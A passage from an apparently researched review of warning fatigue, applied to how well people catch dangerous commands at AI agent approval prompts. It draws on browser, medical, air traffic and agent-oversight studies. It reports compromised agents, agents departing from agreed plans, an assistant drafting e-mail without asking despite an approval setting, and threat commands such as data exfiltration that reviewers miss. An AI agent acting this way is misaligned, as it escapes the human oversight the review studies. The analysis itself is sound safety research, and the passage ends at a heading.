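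In Akhawe and Felt's data, the most common certificate error in Chrome was an issuer that the computer didn't trust. It made up 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4% of those. People also responded faster to untrusted issuers, taking less than 1.7 seconds about half the time, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But they also point out that a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. Regular visitors to a site with an untrusted issuer may respond quickly because they have already decided to trust it.

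Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox by default remembered a decision to proceed, whereas Chrome showed the warning again each time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%, while the same behavior in Chrome produces ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Approval rates for AI agents have the same weakness, because an option such as "don't ask again" removes the easiest approvals from the count.

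To isolate the effect of design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. (SSL is the older name for the technology that encrypts web connections.) The experiment covered seven versions of the warning, shown 130,754 times over ten days in August 2013. People clicked through 67.9% of the normal Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. After allowing for an extra dialog that real Firefox users had to confirm, they attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates to design. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made almost no difference. Requiring a second click had almost no effect either, since 98% of those who clicked once also clicked the second time.

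A bolder redesign had a much larger effect. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's warning in simpler language, used a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". In a month-long experiment in mid-2014, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9% (of 4,551 warnings) to 58.3% (of 4,633). The share was 32.1% with the new wording in the old design, so nearly all of the gain came from the buttons and layout. After Google released the new version to everyone, the share rose from 37% of 24.7 million warnings to 62% of 20.2 million, and was still 61% several months later.

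People didn't understand the new warning much better, however. In a survey with two possible answers, 49.2% of those who saw the new text correctly said that a hacker might read their e-mail, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text. The rest thought that their computer might get malware. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion with little or no gain in sensitivity. If nearly all certificate warnings are false, the share of warnings that people heed is almost the same as their false alarm rate. The redesign therefore mostly made more people turn back from harmless sites. It probably stopped more attacks too, but Felt and colleagues had no way to count them. They accept turning people back needlessly as the safer kind of mistake. Low click-through rates might also push website owners to fix their certificates,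 according to the report on the earlier experiment. A reviewer of AI agents has less reason to accept needless denials. If a new screen made her deny 60% of harmless commands, she would probably turn off the agent or the prompts.

Google then varied how often the warning appeared by changing how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to proceed. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to six policies, ranging from a single session to three months. Across 1,614,542 warnings, people heeded between 56% and 70%, depending on the policy, although the warning was the same. Some of that difference may come from the counting effect described above, since Chrome shows no warning on repeat visits while it remembers the decision, and those visits go uncounted.

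Weinberger and Felt also looked for signs of mistakes without knowing which warnings were true. They measured how often people who had overridden a warning heeded the same warning when it came back. They call this the regret rate, but admit that it doesn't measure what people feel. The makers of AI agents could easily measure it too, by asking again after a while about a permission that the user had granted permanently.

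Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a real warning. They gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, and these depended on the context. No single failure, such as habituation, dominated, though the survey may understate habituation because people are often unaware of it. Taken with the telemetry, the answers make it hard to believe that users simply ignore warnings. The click-through rate ranged from 7% to 70% with the same technology and much the same public, and it depended heavily on the warning's design and how often the warning was false.

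### Drug alerts that experts checked afterwards

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe, for example because the patient has an allergy or takes another drug that interacts with it. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. A 2020 review by Tahmina Poly and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gives nearly the same range. A 2024 meta-analysis by Felisberto and colleagues puts the average override rate for drug interaction alerts at about 90%.

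Overrides of medical alerts are easier to judge than overrides of browser warnings, because experts can review the patient's record and decide whether the doctor was right. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for American outpatient clinics in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Between 2009 and 2011, doctors and other prescribers received 157,483 alerts and overrode 52.6% of them. The experts judged 53% of a sample of overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

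These numbers give a minimum miss rate. If 47% of the overrides were mistakes, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 25% of all alerts. They accepted another 47% of all alerts. If every acceptance was warranted, 72% of the alerts deserved attention and prescribers missed about a third of those. If some acceptances were needless, fewer alerts deserved attention and the miss rate was higher. The experts reviewed only overrides, so the data can't show how much higher. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, so one hospital's figure isn't a reliable estimate for another.

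Expert judgements of whether a warning was rightly overridden seem to track harm, although hindsight can bias them and experts can disagree. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care units and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential injuries from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Appropriate overrides still preceded about two fifths of these injuries because they were much more common. Counting every bad outcome as a miss would therefore exaggerate the doctors' errors, since a reasonable decision to dismiss a warning sometimes turns out badly.

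In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians override alerts because they are overloaded with work and information or because repeated alerts have desensitized them. They followed 112 primary care clinicians from 2010 to 2013. The likelihood that clinicians accepted a reminder about care a patient was due fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Workload as such had no detectable effect, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time.

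Simple habituation doesn't easily explain the last result, and clinicians may have another reason not to accept repeated reminders. A clinician who decided in March that a reminder didn't apply to her patient has no reason to accept it in June. Ancker and colleagues describe repeated alerts as probably uninformative and suggest that software should stop showing them. That advice is sound whether clinicians have stopped reading the repeats or have read them and disagree. A reviewer sees the same kind of repeat when an agent asks permission for the same harmless command twenty times a day.

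### False conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will soon be too close together. Many of these alerts are false, and people often fear that controllers will start to ignore them all. Researchers can test this with radar recordings, which show where the aircraft went and whether a controller changed their course.

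Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied recordings around 495 conflict alerts from American centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the study found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Their companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

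The controllers seem to have been ignoring the right alerts. An override rate doesn't show this because it measures only the share of alerts without a response. Someone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that false alerts made the controllers careless.

Air traffic controllers could safely leave many alerts unanswered because they had their own view of the traffic. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of aircraft flying too low, from 22 American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the altitude warnings between airports, or to 44% and 61% nearer to airports. None of the unanswered alerts or warnings led to an operational error, the official term for aircraft getting closer than the rules allow. When controllers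 did act on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They urged the US Federal Aviation Administration to make reducing such alerts a top priority, partly because they might make controllers less responsive to a real emergency. But Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the software that generates the alerts. Allendoerfer's estimate is higher than Wickens's, probably because it includes true alerts about conflicts that a controller was already resolving. Wickens and colleagues have better evidence on whether false alerts make controllers less responsive to true ones, because they compared centres with different rates of false alerts.

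That evidence is limited because the comparison involves only five centres, which may differ in other ways, and the sample contains only about 270 true alerts. If controllers ignored one true alert in 300, a sample of that size would contain no such case about 40% of the time. The Federal Aviation Administration commissioned the 2007 study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, so such failures do occur.

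The American results also don't cover systems that are almost always wrong. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and classified 313 as false. Two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers there still respond. Controllers may still trust a system when about half of its alerts are false, but stop trusting it when 99% are.

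A high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself make people miss real dangers. Controllers seem to avoid this because they watch the traffic themselves and use the alert as a second check. A programmer who has followed her agent's work closely may be in a similar position when a prompt appears. One who switches over from another task has only the prompt to go on, so the browser and drug records are probably a better guide to how she will respond than the controllers' records.

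### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

In undercover checkpoint tests, the testers know which items screeners should catch, so they don't have to work out afterwards which cases were real. In June 2015, ABC News reported, citing officials briefed on the results, that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts. The department's inspector general, John Roth, classified the full report, and the government has not published the test methods or the results for each airport.

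Roth described the tests in general terms to Congress in November 2015. His auditors, who had no special training in beating airport security, had tested eight airports of different sizes. The results were consistent and, in his words, "disappointing and troubling". He blamed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. A short public summary of a second round, released in September 2017, again reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gave no failure rate. ABC News, citing an unnamed source, put the rate at around 80%. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the covert tests of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. Staff had referred nine vulnerabilities to the TSA's process for fixing them since 2015, and the agency had formally resolved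 none of them by September 2018.

The screeners caught three of 70 attempts, or 4%. If the tests were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate would be somewhere between about 1% and 12%, but the testers chose what to hide and where, so it could fall outside that range. No one published how often the same screeners stopped harmless passengers, so d′ can't be calculated.

The bigger difficulty is that the 67 checkpoint failures may include failures of equipment as well as of people. If the body scanner showed nothing, the screener had no evidence to act on. Threat image projection does test the screener, because the planted weapon always appears on the X-ray screen. To show where checkpoints fail, the TSA would need to publish, for each covert test, whether the equipment displayed the item, whether the screener noticed it and what the screener then did.

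## Experiments in which people check AI agents

The covert airport tests couldn't show whether a screener had missed a weapon or the scanner had never displayed it. Investigators can avoid this problem more easily with an AI agent, by putting a dangerous command on the screen and recording the answer. Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers denied it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%.

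Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Repetition could produce a drop of that size. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, and 50 such reductions would lower a 17% rate to about 5%. The close match is partly luck, because the students in that experiment saw about five warnings a day, while the testers saw all their prompts in one session.

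The early and late groups may also have contained different kinds of people. If sessions lasted a fixed time, testers who approved without reading would have got through the most prompts, and they would have missed the dangerous command wherever it appeared. Anthropic could rule this out by comparing testers who saw the command early with those who saw it late, including only those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids the problem by following the same 400 reviewers of agents' code over time. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, but this doesn't show whether they also missed more problems.

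### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′, and the possible values vary widely. If the testers denied 3% of harmless commands throughout, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users deny in ordinary use, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early in a session to 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If their false alarm rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, their d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they only became more willing to approve commands.

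The testers also had little to lose. They weren't working in their own code, and a command that would wreck a real project does no lasting harm in a test environment. Some testers may have recognized the danger and reasonably decided that it didn't matter. In the online banking study mentioned earlier, people using their own passwords were half as likely to ignore every warning sign as people playing a role, so programmers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a programmer working alone. Having little to lose seems likely to have had the larger effect, but we can't tell from this study.

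Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default in most of its plans. That reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The study includes no examples of the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. But the sample was large, and an outside vendor recorded the answers. Even if programmers' true catch rate were three times the measured rate, they would still approve more than half of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

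### More catches in less time

Players of a browser game had a much higher catch rate. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces the game, which gives players one minute to approve or deny a programming agent's commands. Players lose points for approving threats and for blocking harmless commands, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs with 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them.

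Players had roughly six seconds for each command, yet they caught nearly five times as large a share of the threats as Anthropic's testers did. The most obvious reason is that the players were looking for threats. They had been warned, they saw threats often, and they learned of their mistakes at once through penalties. They also had no other work to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had a programming task to finish and no reason to expect a dangerous command.

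If both groups were equally good at recognizing danger, the gap between 13.6% and 66.3% would correspond to a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations in their cut-offs. In Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 2% moved people's cut-off by about 0.8 standard deviations. Rarity could therefore plausibly explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The commands also differed, and some of the game's threats may have been easier to spot.

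Nobody played the game without a time limit, so its results can't show how much the limit lowered the catch rate. The players also chose to take part, and people who enjoy testing their security knowledge may know more than average. A proper test would randomly assign people from the same group to either one minute or unlimited time, with the same commands and the same share of threats.

Players missed more towards the end of the one-minute game. The game's developer grouped the runs by how many commands the player had completed, leaving out players who blocked everything. In each group, players improved over the first few commands and then began to miss more. The developer suggests that players may have tired, or may have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. Rushing seems the better explanation in such a short game, and it fits the diffusion model.

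Results also varied widely around the average. In 7% of the runs, the player approved every command. In 35.2%, the player caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. A run contained only three or four threats on average, so even catching all of them is weak evidence that a player would catch nearly every threat in a longer test.

### Judging commands by their appearance

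The differences between commands are more informative than the average, because the same pool of players judged them all under the same clock. scalex.dev sorts the threats into four categories:

| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
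| Reading files beyond the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players were best at catching commands that look destructive, but they also blocked harmless commands that look destructive. In 45% of cases they refused to let the agent delete a folder of build output, which programmers routinely clear and recreate, and in 43% they refused to let it stop a process that was occupying a network port. In 59% of cases they blocked a harmless change to the address from which the agent downloads packages. These are some of the worst cases, and the developer doesn't report the overall false alarm rate.

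The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`. They approved it 64.7% of the time, so they blocked it less often than the harmless change of address. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and players could see its contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran outside code.

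More time might have helped here, because the evidence was on the screen. It would have helped less with a command to display the user's shell profile, a file of personal settings. The game counts this command as a threat, but 45.9% of players approved it. Some programmers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so a player who knows her own file contains no secrets could reasonably approve the command. "Cancel my job" raised the same problem of deciding what counts as dangerous.

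### Checks that don't test the right thing

Reviewers can also check an agent's work at length and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before accepting its work.

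The participants had far more evidence than an approval prompt provides, and the study reports no time limit. Even so, they resolved only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

Participants did some checking before most of the misses. They did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases, but in 23 of them they only did something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its code. In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges, and its code ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the total wasn't zero.

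Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases. In five of these, they didn't realize what the evidence meant, and in another four they saw the defect but failed to fix it. Those four would count as catches at an approval prompt, where a reviewer only has to deny the action. Counting them raises the catch rate over both rounds from 39% to about 45%.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether people noticed that something was odd and whether they knew what was wrong. They recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering e-mail or preparing a medical report. In every task, an attack had compromised the agent helping the participant, so its work was biased or wrong, or it leaked private information. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual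 or questionable. Li and colleagues counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe correctly what had happened.

Participants who received only a general warning at the start perceived 8.6% of the attacks and identified 2.7%. Judging by the tables, these are percentages of tasks (about 47 and 15 out of 549), although Li and colleagues present them as percentages of people. Across all groups, including those given stronger warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

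Neither figure measures how often participants would deny an action. A participant could feel uneasy and still accept the agent's work, or answer "unsure" because of a harmless oddity. At an approval prompt, a vague suspicion might be enough to make someone deny the action, so the 8.6% is closer to a denial rate. But someone who can't say what is wrong won't know what to tell the agent to do instead, and may approve the same thing in another form. Every task contained an attack, so the study also didn't measure how often people would suspect an honest agent.

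### Confidence and expertise

Dissanayake's participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. They failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Payne's hurried students usually knew when they had pressed the wrong key, but these programmers believed that the code was correct, so a chance to change their answer a few seconds later would have helped few of them.

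People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Their eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable sign of whether they would find a defect, so an employer couldn't rely on a camera or smartwatch to show whether a reviewer was really checking.

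Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, but participants who found a defect also needed time to correct it. Differences between tasks also suggest that more time alone is not enough. Participants caught 75% of the defects in the billing task in an average of 6.1 minutes. In a task about merging overlapping class times, they spent an average of 8.7 minutes and caught 8%. The agent's code for that task also merged back-to-back classes, which participants would notice only if they thought to test that case.

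The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In Dissanayake's study, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the trend is in the expected direction. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Li and colleagues report that people with advanced technical expertise noticed fewer attacks than everyone else, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". With the general warning, experts noticed the attack in 6.8% of tasks (about 14 of 207) and the others in 9.6% (about 33 of 342). Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of what the agent produces and trust the process behind it. That may happen, but the evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks is weak. The difference could easily be due to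 chance, and the experts were also more likely to get the programming tasks, where the attacks may have been harder to notice. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave people no visible protection in these tasks.

Participants who said beforehand that they often double-checked AI systems also perceived no more attacks than those who didn't. Those who distrusted the agent during a task perceived far more, 23% compared with 7%, but Li and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so noticing something odd may have caused the distrust.

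### Warnings and visible failures

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. The table gives the share of attacks that participants perceived with each.

| Warning | Share perceived |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer, shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| Icon and reminder beside every answer from the agent | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the work when the agent's output is suspicious | 25.0% |

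Only 24% of people in the first group noticed the disclaimer, so interrupting people seems to help. But even when the software stopped them at a suspicious output and made them acknowledge the alert, they reported nothing unusual in three quarters of cases. The researchers also knew where the attacks were in the experiment, while a real system would miss some and interrupt people over harmless work.

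The alert helped most where people could easily check the output. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share of attacks that people noticed from 6% to 40% in the cover-letter task and from 10% to 50% in a web-search task. In a trip-planning task, which required comparing prices, the share rose only from 8% to 15%. Probably only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the individual figures are rough. This pattern fits the theory that a pause helps only if the reviewer can use it to find evidence.

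The comparison of the three warnings is in some doubt, however, because the paper says the groups had about 100 people each, but its results give 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if the researchers kept everyone in the group they started in, and the paper doesn't explain why the numbers changed. Warnings may also give people false reassurance. People who saw one of the two stronger warnings but missed the attack often came to trust the agent more, and some said the warnings made the system seem safer.

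A visible failure can also act as a warning. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, they resolved only 1 of 11 (9.1%). The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert for a short time and that one success is enough to undo this. In interviews, several participants said they were more suspicious after an error.

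The 11 cases are too few to rely on, and they come from just six people. The results also don't quite fit the explanation that the extra alertness wore off. Participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of the silent defects, so the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or chance and the difficulty of the tasks played a large part. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, though such an adjustment is rough with so few cases.

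The improvement from 28% to 51% between the rounds is based on more cases. Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done in wider testing, and many learned that they had accepted faulty code. In the second round, participants did extra checks about as often as before, but they chose relevant checks more often and understood the results more often. Specific feedback may teach people what to look for. But participants had also had more practice by then, and all of them got the feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

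Participants' explanations suggest that they sometimes saved effort on purpose. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a more serious task more. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one blamed unchecked work on a lack of discipline, not of awareness, while another said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped checking. So people neglect checking both deliberately and through lapses of attention, and the same person may do each at different times.

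### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for human supervision. Dark patterns are website designs that push people into choices they might not want, such as pre-ticked boxes or confusingly worded questions. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone on such websites. For another eight tasks, they watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, and could stop it if they disagreed with what it did. Nobody had told them the study was about manipulation.

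People avoided the manipulation more often when they supervised an AI agent than when they worked alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text reports an improvement for 14, but its table doesn't support that.) The unweighted average was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. The rate rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes, but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that misleadingly suggested that people had to register. About 11 people did each task in each way, so one or two people can change the percentage for a single pattern considerably.

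Much of this result is due to the agent. Tang and colleagues also tested Operator without a supervisor, and it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns. In the other five, it stopped and asked the user what to do. Those five, which include pre-ticked boxes, trick questions and forced registration, best show what the people contributed. On average, participants avoided them 54% of the time when supervising the agent and 33% when working alone. That looks like a useful gain, but it may come from the agent's pause rather than from anything the supervisor noticed.

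People noticed fewer dark patterns while supervising the agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of the tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and ignored the rest of the page. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People often avoided a manipulation, even if they hadn't spotted it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

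This suggests a lower criterion rather than better sensitivity. But all the websites in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study couldn't measure how often such supervisors would stop the agent when nothing was wrong. Participants were also under less pressure than real users because they watched a recording and didn't have to wait for a slow agent or explain an unfinished purchase.

### Comparing the five experiments

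The table compares the experiments. "Prevalence" is the share of commands or tasks that contained a danger, and each catch rate uses that study's own definition of success.

| Study | Prevalence | Forewarned? | Time limit | Evidence available | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | No, but they knew of an evaluation | None reported | The text of a clearly dangerous command | 13.6% denied |
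| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Yes | One minute per game | The command and a log, sometimes ambiguous | 66% blocked |
| Li and colleagues | Every task | By warnings of different strength | None reported | The agent's output and task files, often hard to check | 8.6% to 25% perceived |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One task in three had a silent defect | Told that the checks were incomplete | None reported | The full code, which they could run | 28%, then 51% resolved |
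| Tang and colleagues | Every task | No | None reported | A recording of the agent on the website | 85% avoided, 72% without the agent |

The catch rates don't track any single column of the table. The studies with the highest prevalence had both the lowest and the highest catch rates, because participants didn't know that every task contained a danger and because the dangers were so different. The only study with a strict time limit has a fairly high catch rate, but it would be wrong to conclude from this table that time pressure helps reviewers. It would be equally wrong to attribute the whole difference between 13.6% and 66% to rarity.

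Comparisons within a study are safer, and they support three conclusions. Some dangers are much harder to catch than others under identical conditions, as both the game and the programming tasks show. Warnings that interrupt people probably make them notice more, though there is doubt about the size of Li's groups. People probably also catch fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts, unless the testers who reached 50 were much less careful from the start.

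None of the five experiments varied prevalence or the time limit while keeping everything else the same. The best evidence for those effects still comes from the laboratory tasks with guns, luggage and e-mails. None of the five experiments reports an overall false alarm rate either, so it remains unknown how well people can tell an agent's dangerous actions from its harmless ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a design that could measure this, since only seven of the agent's 18 actions go beyond the task the user assigned.

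## Records and interviews from people who use AI agents at work

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's actions, what they turn down, and how many people no longer get approval prompts. They can't show what share of dangerous commands people catch, because nobody plants such commands in ordinary work to test them.

### Prompts and plans

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August its figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted both in the same way, but if it did, denials fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Denials would fall if users read prompts less carefully, or if the agent improved and proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The growing use of standing permissions probably isn't the cause, since they remove the easiest approvals from the count, which should lower the approval rate.

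Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is probably right, since someone who rejects a plan has usually read at least part of it. People who click through prompts evidently still do some reviewing.

But closer reading may explain only part of the gap. A programmer can reject a plan because she prefers another design, or because seeing it written out reminds her of something she forgot to ask for. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they work with agents. One negotiates over plans by asking why the agent proposes two classes (units of code) or a particular folder layout, which are matters of taste and engineering rather than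 danger. If people read plans and prompts with equal care but found something to improve in 39% of plans and only 3% of commands, the rejection rates would match what Anthropic found. A fairer test would plant the same dangerous step in some plans and some prompts and compare how often people catch it.

People who read plans carefully may even check the agent's later work less. Several developers in Dhanorkar's study assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work. But agents don't always keep to their plans. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agents' failures from Reddit for *Babysitting AI Agents*, and in 11.5% of them the agent had departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. A plan is also less specific than a command. "Cancel the old job" may be a sensible step, but it doesn't show which job the agent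 will delete.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users have chosen to see fewer approval prompts. In Claude Code they can write an allow rule, a setting that lets every command of a certain form run without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

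Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind permits nearly as much as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run any code, while in the second, about a quarter of active users did.

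A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once stopped the prompts for a harmless test command and people who never see a prompt.

A catch rate measured on prompts overstates the protection that people provide, because some sessions run without prompts. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, reviewers who catch 60% of the dangerous actions they see stop only 45% overall. Allow rules, which let some actions run without a prompt, reduce the figure further. The loss may be smaller if people mainly skip prompts where little can go wrong. One developer in Dhanorkar's study lets the agent "run wild" on demonstration software, while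 another, who works on a larger system, reads and approves every line.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how approval habits change with experience. According to The Decoder, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users. In the study's text, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprints, Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from new users approving each action beforehand to experienced users stepping in when something needs correcting.

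The two trends fit together partly because someone who gets prompts can stop the agent by answering "no", while someone who doesn't has to interrupt it. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean more attention. The comparison also involves different people. The interruption figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study. If the same is true of the automatic-approval figures, anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

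*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, reports a slightly lower interruption rate for Claude Code, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns depending on how much of the code the agent writes. Users more often waited for the agent to finish a turn and then asked for corrections. Interrupting and correcting afterwards both work well for a badly designed function, but they are little use against a command that publishes a password, because the damage is done before anyone can respond.

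Comparing vendors is difficult because products differ in what they ask about. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to approve or deny what the agent did in its remote browser. In the Claude assistant, they chose the setting "Needs approval", but Claude still created an e-mail draft without asking. A hidden label marked the action as not requiring approval, and the researchers concluded that a language model sometimes reviews actions without the user's knowledge. An e-mail draft is fairly harmless, but a user who believes she sees every action may assume that nothing has happened when no prompt appears. The approval rate for such a product also depends on which actions the software allows without asking.

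### Serious harm in flagged sessions

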